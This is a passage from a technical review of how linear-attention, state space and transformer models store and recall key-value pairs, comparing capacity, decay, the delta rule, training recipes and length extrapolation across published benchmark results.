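| 7 under $a$ | 7, 5 | 12, 10.4 | 7, 6.6 |

With the delta rule, the latest write always reads back correctly, and the old 2 stops interfering once the 7 replaces it. But each write still disturbs the other key, so only the most recent pair is free of crosstalk, which favours recent pairs over old ones.

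Koren and colleagues tested an additive memory on this problem by giving each key several values in turn and asking for the last one. A single layer scored about 50 per cent with two values per key and about 33 per cent with three, as expected from picking one of the stored values at random. Two layers with the same total state size did better. The first layer could read back the old value and the second could write the difference between the new value and the old, which is in effect the delta rule split across two layers.

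Decay handles old values more crudely, by shrinking everything in the memory at each step. If each write shrinks the earlier contents by a factor of 0.99, crosstalk never exceeds that of about 50 equally strong pairs, however many the model has read. But a pair from 100 writes ago has only 37 per cent of its original strength. Decay therefore makes recent pairs easier to recall and older ones harder, which helps if most queries concern recent pairs but hurts if a test covers all pairs equally.

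Lim and Yoon (2026) calculate in *Naju* that a model must retain at least 99.966 per cent of a stored value at each step to keep half of it after 2,048 steps. In some gated models, a single gate sets both retention and write strength, and the two add up to at most 1, so the write strength can then be at most 0.034 per cent. Weak writing does no harm if all pairs are written equally weakly, since a later layer can scale up the readout. It is a problem when one new value has to outweigh an old one that the memory has preserved almost completely.

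Lim and Yoon's model, Naju, has separate gates for retention and writing. They compared it with other models at 2,048 tokens, four times the training length. The retention test required models to recall scattered key-value pairs, and the update test required the latest state after many updates. Naju scored 99 per cent on retention and 89 per cent on updates. xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM, scored 100 and 73 per cent, and Mamba scored 62 and 77 per cent. Gated linear attention (GLA), which lets each channel decay at its own rate, scored 7 per cent on retention and 88 per cent on updates. The low scores may partly reflect poor length extrapolation, since all the models were tested beyond their training length. Still, GLA's results are consistent with strong decay, which clears out old values but loses distant pairs.

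### One layer with thousands of pairs

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* also tested the scaling rule at the size of a real language model's layer. Each layer of the language models in the study has eight heads of 128 by 128 entries, for a total of 131,072. At one correct answer per 36 entries, a layer should retrieve about 3,600 pairs.

The study trained single layers of this size on MQAR, gradually raising the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, which is linear attention with the delta rule, retrieved 3,442 pairs, or 84 per cent. Plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, or 74 per cent. These results are 5 and 17 per cent below the prediction, which is close given that the prediction was based on states 32 to 512 times smaller. They also show that when a layer with a state this large fails on a few dozen pairs, the cause can't be lack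 of capacity.

The delta rule's lead of 424 pairs did not carry over to copying. The copying test uses random tokens and gives a single layer the correct previous token at each step, so one mistake does not cause later ones. Writing and decay are switched off while the layer reproduces the tokens, so the test measures only what it stored while reading. Small layers correctly copied about one token per 30 entries, close to the ratio for MQAR. The next table gives the results for layers with 131,072 entries and 4,096 tokens to copy, from a vocabulary of 32,000.

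| Layer | Delta rule | Decay | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | None | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | Yes | None | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | One rate per head | 3,605 |
| GLA, simplified | No | One rate per head | 3,428 |
| GLA | No | One rate per channel | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Yes | One rate per channel | 1,988 |

Plain linear attention did slightly better than DeltaNet, so the delta rule does not seem to increase capacity in general when there is nothing to overwrite. But it does change which items the model retains. In smaller layers, the models with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, as the example with two keys suggests. For linear attention and GLA, the ratio was 0.88.

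KDA has the most flexible update in the table but copied the fewest tokens, because many of its key channels decay too fast for long storage. In 44 per cent of its key channels, stored content lost half its strength in less than one token. For GLA the share was 31 per cent. Nearly all the other channels kept at least 95.8 per cent of their content over 4,096 steps. In effect, KDA was using 72 of the 128 channels in each head for long storage.

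KDA's decay gates could have stayed almost fully open in every channel, as they did in Gated DeltaNet, so its lower accuracy came from what it learned in training, not from the size of its state. Switching off decay in the trained KDA layer cut its accuracy from 48.5 to 0.4 per cent, because the rest of the layer had adapted to the decay. The same change made no difference to Gated DeltaNet. Each model was trained only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the closed channels explain the large gap between KDA and DeltaNet well.

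In the same study, small DeltaNet layers copied ordinary text more accurately than random tokens. This is expected from the counting argument, because text is partly predictable and so contains less information per token. Whether complete language models learn to use this much storage is a separate question.

### When the standard test becomes too easy

According to the estimate, 99 per cent accuracy with 4,096 possible values takes about 41 entries per pair, or 2,600 entries for 64 pairs. Four 32-by-32 heads hold 4,096 entries. Many modern layers therefore have ample room for the loads that became standard in 2023, and a perfect score at those loads does not show how much more they could hold.

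Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, compared ten two-layer models with a width of 128 on 16 and 64 pairs. Seven scored above 99.8 per cent on a version of MQAR that shows each pair three times. A model based on Kalman filters scored 85 per cent, and two versions of Mamba-3 scored 12 and 13 per cent. Okpekpe and Orvieto had got the original Mamba to solve MQAR by tuning it carefully, so the low Mamba-3 scores probably reflect the shared training recipe more than the architecture.

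To separate the models, Hejabi and colleagues changed what happens between the three showings. In the volatile version, each key's value has a 30 per cent chance of changing before the second showing and again before the third, and the model must return the latest value. In the noisy version, the true value stays the same, but each showing has a 25 per cent chance of displaying a wrong value. A third version combines the two. No fixed write strength suits both conditions, because a memory should overwrite its contents more strongly when values change than when they are noisy.

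The Voltic model computes its write strength from learned estimates of how fast values are changing and how noisy they are. The Voltic-D variant treats the uncertainty in each memory coordinate as independent, while Voltic-Q tracks correlations over short blocks of tokens. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. The last two rows are calculated from the probabilities in the task.

| Model or strategy | Standard | Volatile | Noisy | Both |
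|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-D | 100.0% | 99.3% | 88.3% | 69.9% |
| Voltic-Q | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 72.9% |
| KDA | 100.0% | 48.8% | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 99.9% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 65.1% |
| xLSTM | 100.0% | 86.4% | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Always naming the latest value shown | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible strategy | 100% | 100% | 89.1% | 75% |

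Judged against the calculated rows, Voltic-D's 88.3 per cent on the noisy version is nearly perfect, because even an ideal model has to guess when all three showings disagree. In the combined version, no strategy beats naming the latest value shown, because the third showing is slightly more likely to be right even when the first two agree on a different value. With these probabilities, a model gains nothing by telling a change from an error, although Hejabi and colleagues describe the latest showing as insufficient in this version. The volatile and noisy versions together are a better test of that ability.

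KDA's result on the volatile version is surprising, because the delta rule replaces old values. Its accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 19 points, and Hejabi and colleagues report that it succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. The transformer keeps every showing in its cache and could attend to the last one, yet it scored about 3 per cent. After a warm-up on sequences that showed each pair only once, the transformer recovered much of its accuracy on all three harder versions, within the same total training budget. Both models had enough memory, so their low scores came from training.

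## Direct comparisons at tens of thousands of tokens, and how training changes them

Most models in these capacity experiments process no more than a few thousand tokens. The best-known comparison at much greater lengths, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, covers several architectures trained on single-query recall with 30,000, 64,000 and 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30 symbols. Only Hyena solved the task. The table gives the accuracies from the version published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

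| Model | 30,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Transformer with FlashAttention | 32.4% | 26.7% | Out of memory |
| Transformer with standard attention | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| RWKV | 12.4% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| H3 | 8.4% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS) | 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Attention-Free Transformer (AFT) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

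FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in blocks, so it never stores the whole table of scores. For a single head and a batch of 32 sequences of 30,000 tokens, that table would take about 115 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. AFT combines gates with a convolution whose filter the model stores directly.

Hyena scores almost perfectly at 131,000 tokens, while attention scores poorly at 30,000 and the other alternatives to attention show almost no recall at that length. For this task, the result supports the conclusion of *Hyena Hierarchy* that transformers are not the only models capable of difficult in-context learning. But the task hardly tests memory over 131,000 tokens, and the low scores probably have more to do with training than with architecture.

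### Thousands of copies of every pair

Each key keeps the same value throughout a sequence, and 131,072 tokens have room for about 65,536 key-value pairs. *Hyena Hierarchy* does not state how many of the 30 symbols can serve as keys. Each distinct pair occurs about 4,400 times if half the symbols are keys and half are values, or about 2,200 times if all 30 can be keys. At 30,000 tokens, each pair still occurs about 1,000 or 500 times, respectively.

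When keys are drawn at random from a set of 15, the last copy of the right pair is on average about 15 pairs, or 30 tokens, before the query. A model that retained only the last 200 tokens could therefore still answer 99.9 per cent of the queries. With 30 keys, it would need the last 400 tokens.

*Hyena Hierarchy* mentions that pairs repeat and points out that a larger vocabulary puts the copies further apart. It also argues that a model that can look further back effectively sees more data. The extra copies may help a model that stores each pair imprecisely, but a model that stores pairs exactly needs only the nearest copy.

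Because the pairs repeat, it is unlikely that the other models failed for the usual reasons, such as being unable to look back far enough. At 131,000 tokens, the paper also reports a test of a Hyena layer with stored filters of only 64 tokens. A window of that size holds 32 pairs, and with 15 keys it includes the right one about 89 per cent of the time, yet the model scored 0.5 per cent.

Capacity can't explain much either, because the memory never has to hold more than 30 pairs. In an additive memory without decay, writing every pair about 4,400 times strengthens the right value and the crosstalk together, so the ratio between them is nearly the same as if each pair had been written once.

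Dilution should not weaken the transformer's matching head either, since the number of matching tokens grows in proportion to the length. With 15 keys, one token in 30 is a value that follows the right key. To give those tokens 90 per cent of the weight between them, the head needs a margin of

$$\ln(29 \times 9) \approx 5.6,$$

whether the sequence has 2,000 tokens or 64,000. Only the previous-token head has a harder job in a longer sequence, because it must still pick out a single token.

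### Scores below chance

A model that always gives the same answer will be right 6.7 per cent of the time if half of the 30 symbols are values, or 3.3 per cent if any of them can be the answer. Seven of the scores in the table are below 3.3 per cent. A model with too little memory would still score at least that by guessing among the possible answers, so a score of 0.1 per cent looks more like a failed training run.

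The transformer's score of 26.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens is harder to interpret because it may reflect very little real lookup. If two keys can share a value, naming the most frequent value in each sequence would score about 20 per cent with 15 keys and 15 values.

Most of the alternatives to Hyena had already failed at only 2,048 tokens. The next table gives these results from the same paper.

| Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | 10 symbols | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 40 symbols |
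|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| H3 | 92% | 60% | 13% | 10% |
| AFT | 55% | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| Stored short filters | 32% | 11% | 10% | 8% |

With 30 symbols, H3 scored 13 per cent at 2,048 tokens and 8.4 per cent at 30,000, so the extra length accounts for little of its failure. Going from 10 symbols to 30 without changing the length had lowered its score by 79 points. Hyena did slightly better at 30,000 tokens than at 2,048, which is expected if more copies make the task easier. The transformer, by contrast, scored 92 per cent at 2,048 tokens, not far behind Hyena, but lost 60 points by 30,000.

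### Two thousand training sequences

All the models in the comparison had two layers and a width of 64. They trained on 2,000 sequences for 200 epochs in batches of 32, or about 12,500 updates. *Hyena Hierarchy* states that transformers can solve longer recall tasks if they fit in memory and have enough training examples, but that with only 2,000 examples they struggle to find a solution that generalises.

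A training set of 2,000 sequences is very small for this task, because each sequence has one query and so provides only one answer. The hardest setting in Okpekpe and Orvieto's later multi-query experiments provided 6.4 million answers. A model can also memorise 2,000 answers without learning to look anything up. With 15 possible values, the answers contain about 7,800 bits, while a two-layer transformer of this width has roughly 100,000 weights.

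Training on more data would have taken a lot of compute. At 131,000 tokens per sequence, 200 passes through 2,000 sequences come to 52 billion tokens. The usual MQAR training set has 100,000 sequences, and 200 passes through that many at the same length would come to 2.6 trillion tokens.

Data was scarce at every length, so something else must help explain why the transformer did so much worse at 30,000 tokens than at 2,048. A likely reason is that the induction circuit takes longer to form in longer contexts. Before training, an attention head spreads its weight almost evenly, so near the end of a 30,000-token sequence the preceding token gets about 1/30,000 of it. The first steps towards a previous-token head therefore barely change the output. Muşat and colleagues found that, in a simplified transformer, the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length. If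 the same is true here, going from 2,048 to 30,000 tokens would make it about 215 times longer, but the number of updates stayed the same.

Hyena avoids this obstacle because its short convolutions let it combine neighbouring tokens from the start, without searching the whole sequence for the previous one. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that Hyena learns this kind of recall from few examples, but much weaker evidence about what attention or a fixed-state model can do at 30,000 tokens after adequate training.

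### The follow-up with Orchid

Karami and Ghodsi reported perfect scores for Orchid at up to 128,000 tokens, but the test they used has the same weakness. It has 20 symbols, and if half of them are keys, each pair occurs about 6,500 times in the longest sequences.

The other models' scores also suggest that length was not the difficulty. Monarch Mixer, which replaces attention with structured matrices, scored 99.4 per cent at 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Orchid had the most trouble with the shortest sequences. At 128 tokens with 40 symbols, Karami and Ghodsi had to use three layers of short convolutions to compute the filter, both before and after the Fourier transform, whereas one layer was enough in all other settings. If half the symbols are keys, each pair occurs only about three times in such a sequence.

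Karami and Ghodsi took the other models' results from earlier papers and did not retrain those models under the same conditions. The transformer's scores therefore come from different settings. It scored 100 per cent at 8,000 tokens in a test with 20 symbols, and 32.4 per cent at 30,000 tokens in a test with 30. Those figures do not show where between 8,000 and 30,000 tokens it began to fail, or whether the larger vocabulary contributed to the failure.

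The training set-up also affected Orchid. In a small test with 128 tokens, it learned faster with a cosine transform than with a Fourier transform, and faster still when Karami and Ghodsi normalised the transform. They attribute the first improvement to the cosine transform treating the sequence as if it continued smoothly at its ends, whereas the Fourier transform joins the end to the beginning.

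### A narrow range of learning rates

The 2023 comparison used a base learning rate of 0.0005 for every architecture. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and a value that suits one architecture can prevent another from learning at all. Okpekpe and Orvieto studied this problem in more than 3,000 training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU hours. Their sequences were far shorter than Hyena's, ranging from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, but each pair appeared only once before the queries and the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens.

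Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most learning rates but reached nearly perfect accuracy within a narrow band. If the four learning rates in the original MQAR experiments were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each was 4.6 times the one before, and such a band could easily fall between two of them.

Copying showed the same pattern. Mamba again succeeded only within a narrow band, and its accuracy depended heavily on how Okpekpe and Orvieto had spent its parameters:

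| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with RoPE | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba's total state grows with the number of layers times the width. By that measure, the 24-layer model had about 45 per cent more state than the wide 12-layer one but copied far less accurately, so total memory cannot explain the difference. The deeper model may have been harder to train, or copying may require a single layer to hold most of the string. Accuracy also jumped from 0 to 100 per cent with a 38 per cent increase in width, which is more abrupt than a gradual loss of capacity would suggest, although scoring only whole strings as correct could make a gradual improvement look sudden.

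Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their results for Mamba support this for loads of up to 64 pairs. The claim is too strong in general, because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information however well the model is trained, and their tests did not come close to the loads at which that limit must affect recall.

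In light of the study, the scores in the 2023 table don't show how well H3, RWKV and the others would have done with a proper learning-rate search. Each was trained at a single learning rate, and the range of rates that would have worked may have been narrow. Hyena also has a narrow range on MQAR, but the rate used for the table evidently suited it.

Some newer models are less sensitive. Mamba-2 tolerated a slightly wider range than Mamba, and DeltaNet was about as robust as a transformer, at least up to a width of 256, the largest its code supported. Adding position encodings did not clearly change the accuracy of one-layer Mamba, Hyena, RWKV or H3 models.

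### Switching one component on and off

Whole architectures differ in many ways, so even a well-tuned comparison leaves open which part is responsible for a difference in results. The short-convolution experiment by Boesch and Wee avoids this problem. It tested one-layer models on recalling 32 pairs. The models had a width of 32, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 entries. The convolution spanned four tokens and added only about 500 parameters.

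| Recall of 32 pairs, same learning rate | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 with its erase step removed | 39.0% | 95.8% |

RWKV-7 is a 2025 recurrent model that combines decay with an erase step much like the delta rule's. Removing that step lowers the model's score by 26 points without the convolution but by only 3 with it. Comparing a delta-rule model without a convolution to a Mamba model with one would therefore mostly measure the convolution's effect. Boesch and Wee argue that earlier comparisons had this flaw.

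With the learning rate tuned separately for each version, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0 per cent without the convolution and 99.9 per cent with it. Most of its apparent inability without the convolution therefore came from learning the same solution more slowly or less reliably. Mamba-2 did not recover in the same way.

Part of the remaining difference between models came from the code. Boesch and Wee had written their own version of Mamba-2, which scored 59.2 per cent with the convolution. The official implementation, with the same state size, scored 86.7 per cent at the same learning rate. They then compared it with Gated DeltaNet, with the convolution in place, at three learning rates:

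| Learning rate | Official Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet with short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.003 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 33.0% |

At the highest learning rate, Mamba-2 ranks first by 28 points, but when each model is trained at its best rate, Gated DeltaNet leads by 4.5 points. That lead is probably real (permutation test, p = 0.016), but it is much smaller than the differences caused by the learning rate alone.

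Chance differences between runs can mislead just as badly. In the first three runs, DeltaNet without decay scored 32 points higher than the version with decay, which would have suggested that decay harms recall. After 20 runs of each, the averages were 56.1 per cent without decay and 51.8 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Individual runs without decay ranged from 9 to 93 per cent. The 2023 table gives one number per model and length and doesn't show how much it would vary between runs.

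At a width of 128, every model in the study solved the task at every load up to 32 pairs. The differences above therefore concern small states that must hold many pairs for their size. They may matter less in a large model, unless its load is also much higher.

### Starting with few pairs

Okpekpe and Orvieto found transformers easy to train on loads of up to 64 pairs, but at higher loads transformers can also fail to learn. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) used sequences that list $n$ key-value pairs, then a separator, then all the keys again in random order. There were 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values. The models had two layers, a width of 64 and one attention head per layer. Softmax transformers trained directly on larger values of $n$ did not learn to solve the task.

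Brösamle solved the problem with a curriculum that trained each model on a small number of pairs, then used the weights from its best checkpoint to start training on the next, larger number. The transformers then learned to recall large numbers of pairs, so a score of zero from direct training would have been a misleading measure of what their architecture could do.

Every key in these sequences serves as a query, so a sequence with 1,024 pairs provides 1,024 graded answers. A lack of graded answers therefore can't explain the failure, though it might explain the one in the 2023 comparison. The more likely cause is that the induction circuit is hard to find. At the first query after $n$ pairs, the model has read $2n+2$ tokens, and only one of them holds the answer. If the induction head's attention starts out even, that token gets about 1/18 of the weight with 8 pairs and 1/2,050 with 1,024.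 The previous-token head starts with a similarly small share on its own target. Each head is useful only once the other has begun to work, so the early training signal depends roughly on the product of the two shares.

This reasoning would fit the quadratic law that Muşat and colleagues reported. Under that law, a model would take about 15,000 times as long to form the circuit when trained on sequences of 1,024 pairs (3,073 tokens) as on sequences of 8 pairs (25 tokens). With a curriculum, the model forms the circuit on short sequences and then only has to sharpen it. The warm-up that let the transformer succeed in Hejabi and colleagues' experiments probably worked similarly. Boesch and Wee also succeeded with a curriculum, but theirs varied the gap instead of the load.

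Gated DeltaNet went through the same curriculum, but its accuracy still fell as the load grew. A 64-by-64 state has 4,096 entries, enough for about 128 correct answers per layer at the capacity experiments' ratio of one answer per 32 entries. A model of this size should therefore run out of capacity well before 4,096 pairs, however it is trained. The curriculum fixed the transformer's failure but not Gated DeltaNet's, which is consistent with the first coming from training and the second from limited capacity.

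Brösamle's own model, LEMA (latest exact match attention), needed no curriculum. Each LEMA head turns its query and key vectors into strings of plus and minus ones, finds the most recent key that matches the query exactly, and returns that key's value, or zero if nothing matches. Models trained on only 8 pairs recalled 4,096 pairs almost perfectly, in sequences of 12,289 tokens that showed each pair once. This is a much stricter test of long-range recall than the 2023 comparison, which repeated pairs.

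Training LEMA is awkward because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice of match unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. At the start, most queries would also match nothing and return zero. Brösamle therefore begins with a softer rule called stick-breaking attention and gradually hardens it:

1. Going back from the query, each token takes a share of the weight that the tokens after it have left over. A strong match takes nearly all of it.
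2. During training, the rule becomes stricter about what counts as a match, until only identical strings qualify.
3. The shares then move towards all or nothing.

The hardening fails if the learning rate is too high, so Brösamle lowers the rate for that phase. Stick-breaking attention without the hardening, also trained on 8 pairs, stayed accurate up to a few hundred pairs. Setting its smallest attention shares to zero at test time restored most of the accuracy at 4,096 pairs. The model had evidently learned the right procedure, but the many tiny shares it gave to wrong tokens had added up. This form of dilution limited accuracy only after training had succeeded.

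LEMA solves the task with the usual induction circuit. Each head reads from at most one earlier position, so one can trace the route of every answer directly. The circuit also implies that LEMA should give the latest value when the same key appears with several values, a case absent from training. LEMA did so, whereas the softmax transformer and Gated DeltaNet spread their predictions over the alternatives.

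### Choosing the initial weights

Each stage of a curriculum gives the next one better initial weights. A designer can also try to choose good initial weights directly, which is especially relevant for models with decay. Suppose a state space model starts out retaining 99.9 per cent of its memory at each token. A stored pair still has 60 per cent of its strength after 512 tokens, but only about one ten-trillionth after 30,000. The gradient that would make the model retain the pair for longer shrinks by the same factor, so training at that distance does practically nothing to slow the decay.

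Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that this is why Mamba and Mamba-2 are so sensitive to the learning rate. DeltaNet has no decay, and its delta rule changes the memory only along the direction of the current key, so it does not lose old content simply because time has passed. Okpekpe and Orvieto credit the observation that Mamba's decay weakens distant tokens so quickly to a 2024 paper by Trockman and colleagues, *Mimetic initialization helps state space models learn to recall*. Mimetic initialisation sets the starting weights so that these models learn recall more easily. It doesn't change the architecture or its state size, so any improvement must come from training.

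*Hyena Hierarchy* reports a related comparison of convolutions at 131,000 tokens, in which Hyena's generated filters scored 97.2 per cent and those of CKConv, an earlier method, scored 14.3 per cent. Both methods generate the filter with a neural network of the same size, but Hyena adds its decaying window, which takes effect from the first step, and short stored filters. The paper suggests that Hyena's filters may do better because they are easier to optimise.

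The starting shape of the filters also mattered when the same team trained Hyena on text. The choice of initialisation changed perplexity by up to 5 per cent. Filters that were too smooth at the start slowed training and led to a worse final model, even though the architecture allowed them to change shape during training. Starting with filters that resembled those of a trained model also made the results worse.

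## Recall across long gaps and beyond the training length

A fixed-state model may have to read thousands of distractors between storing a pair and receiving the query. Over that gap, the stored pair can decay, or unneeded information that the model also stored can interfere with it.

### How much survives a long gap

If a model retains a fraction $\lambda$ of its memory at each token, a stored value has $\lambda^n$ of its original strength after $n$ tokens. Small differences in $\lambda$ matter enormously over long gaps:

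| Retained per token | After 1,000 tokens | After 30,000 tokens | After 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | About 10⁻¹³ | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 5% | About 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 74% | 0.003% |
| 0.999999 | 99.9% | 97% | 35% |

A later layer can amplify a faded value, so recall depends on the value's strength relative to everything else in the memory. By the crosstalk estimate used earlier for capacity, the right value must stand about four standard deviations above the noise when there are 4,096 candidate values. Suppose a layer has 131,072 entries and a retention of 0.999, and stores every distractor at full strength, as if it were a pair. By the same estimate, the right value stands 6.4 standard deviations above the noise after 1,000 distractors but only 2.2 after 2,000, and the expected accuracy drops from 99 to 3 per cent.

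Without decay, the same layer would still recall the pair almost perfectly after 2,000 distractors, but after 30,000, accumulated crosstalk would reduce its accuracy to about 2 per cent. Over a gap that long, the model has to stop writing distractors to its memory as well as switch off decay.

### Gates that close on distractors

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, gave state space models a way to do both at once. They let the coefficients of the update depend on the current token. For a state with a single entry, their rule reduces to

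$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\text{a linear function of } x_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When $g_t$ is close to 0, the old content does not fade and the new token does not enter. When $g_t$ is close to 1, the new token replaces what was there. In the full model, a step size $\Delta_t$ plays the same role.

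To keep half of a value over 1,048,576 tokens, the gate $g_t$ must average less than about 0.0000007, which requires an input to the sigmoid of about −14. A trained network can produce such an input if it can tell from each token whether to ignore it.

Gu and Dao tested recall beyond the training length on the induction-head task, where the model only has to remember the token after a special marker. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens.

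| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyena | 100% | 100% | 44.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| H3 | 100% | 80.9% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Attention, xPos | 100% | 99.6% | 67.6% | 7.0% | 7.8% | Not tested |
| Attention, RoPE | 100% | 83.6% | 31.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Attention, absolute positions | 100% | 58.6% | 26.6% | 9.8% | 7.8% | Not tested |

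Mamba had perfect recall at 4,096 times its training length, while no other model generalized beyond twice its training length, including attention with xPos, a position encoding designed for length extrapolation. The attention models ran out of memory beyond 16,384 tokens. Attention models have since narrowed the gap considerably, with better position encodings and sparser attention weights.

The test shows that a model can learn a gate that stays shut for a million tokens, but it barely tests load. The model has to remember one symbol out of 16, which is 4 bits, whereas the values in 64 pairs, each with 4,096 possibilities, contain 768 bits. The marker also never changes, so the gate can open just after it and ignore everything else, while a model doing MQAR cannot tell in advance which pairs it will need.

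A gate does not guarantee the result either. Casti, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric SSMs with LTI Dynamics for Selective Sequence Modeling*, trained Mamba's selective layer by itself, with about 700 parameters, on 16-token sequences. At 128 tokens it scored 34 per cent, while their own model, with about 50 parameters, stayed above 99 per cent. They present their model as proof that selection does not require input-dependent dynamics, since fixed linear systems do most of the processing. But its last step mixes the previous output with a new candidate using a gate computed from the input, the same formula as Gu and Dao's. The comparison is better evidence that a very small selective layer can fail to learn a tight gate than that a model can do without one.

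### When the load grows too

Cao's extrapolation test increases the load and the gap together. The next table gives the accuracies of two-layer models trained on 512-token sequences, with the largest state size (roughly 64,000 entries). The last column shows results with PoST, Cao's change to how the models' states decay.

| Model | 512 tokens, 128 pairs | 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs | 2,048 tokens, 512 pairs | 4,096 tokens, 1,024 pairs | 4,096 tokens, with PoST |
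|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| RWKV-7 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 39.2% | 52.9% |
| GLA | 100% | 97.8% | 67.2% | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 100% | 96.8% | 62.2% | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| RetNet | 99.9% | 47.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 20.7% |

These curves show much worse recall than the perfect result at a million tokens. Yet 64,000 entries should be enough for 1,024 pairs, because the capacity estimate predicts almost perfect recall at 64 entries per pair. Most of the drop in recall at this state size is therefore a failure of length extrapolation. With a quarter of the state, the estimate falls to about 47 per cent at 1,024 pairs. The unmodified models scored between 0 and 11 per cent there, so too little memory and poor extrapolation probably both contributed.

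RetNet, which decays at a fixed rate in each head, did worst. PoST starts from the observation that each channel has a timescale, the number of tokens after which 37 per cent of its content remains. A retention of 0.999 gives a timescale of 1,000. Cao found that in trained Mamba-2 language models, most heads had settled on similar, short timescales. PoST changes two things:

1. It forces the timescales apart, so that each is a multiple of the one before. Cao proves that this spacing is the best possible for approximating dependencies that weaken as a power of distance, as correlations in text roughly do.
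2. It lengthens the slow timescales as the sequence goes on. The slowest grows in proportion to the current position, while the fastest stays constant.

The second change makes stored values decay much more slowly than exponentially. If a channel's timescale always equals the current position, a value stored at position $s$ keeps about $s/t$ of its strength at position $t$. A value from position 500 then has 12.5 per cent of its strength left at position 4,000. With a fixed timescale of 512 tokens, it would have 0.1 per cent left.

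PoST improved most results in the recall test, some by a lot. At half the state size, it raised Gated DeltaNet from 56.7 to 88.9 per cent at 2,048 tokens. The gain cannot come from extra memory, because PoST did not change the state size. The benefit was less consistent on text. Cao trained small language models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and had them find a sentence in a longer passage. In the easiest version, PoST raised a Mamba-2 model with 180 million parameters from 5.6 to 47.4 per cent at the training length, but only from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent at twice that length. It lowered a larger Mamba-2 model's score at 4,096 tokens from 30.4 to 16.2 per cent.

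### Memories that never learned to forget

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested released Mamba-2 language models on passkey retrieval, which hides a five-digit number in a long, repetitive text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, their training length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number came shortly before the question. This differs from the pattern expected from decay, which would remove old content first and leave recent content intact.

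The memory had evidently not faded. In one layer that Chen and colleagues examined, three of eight heads retained more than 99.7 per cent of the first token after 8,000 tokens. They attribute this to a state so large for the training length that the model could keep nearly everything and never had to learn to forget. On longer texts, old content piled up and interfered with the new.

Two experiments support them. In the first, slightly weakening retention and writing, without retraining, improved the models' predictions on long texts. In the second, a model trained from scratch on 512-token sequences got worse at recall beyond that length as training went on, while its recall within 512 tokens improved.

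Chen and colleagues then found that the shortest training length at which a model learns to forget grows in proportion to the state size. Their formula gives about 95,000 tokens for the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, whose state has 19.3 million entries. The longest context from which a model could retrieve the passkey grew much faster, roughly exponentially with state size. After further training, a model with 370 million parameters was nearly perfect at 256,000 tokens. This is consistent with the linear limit on stored pairs because the filler text repeats itself, so a longer context adds almost nothing to remember.

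*How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (Huang, 2024) helps separate the effect of distance on recall from the effect of the distractors' content. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters read 4,096 tokens, twice its training length, and had to retrieve a hidden number. It succeeded 57 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the number's position, when the distractors were one repeated sentence, but never when they were essays. The gaps were the same, so a fixed rate of decay can't account for the difference.

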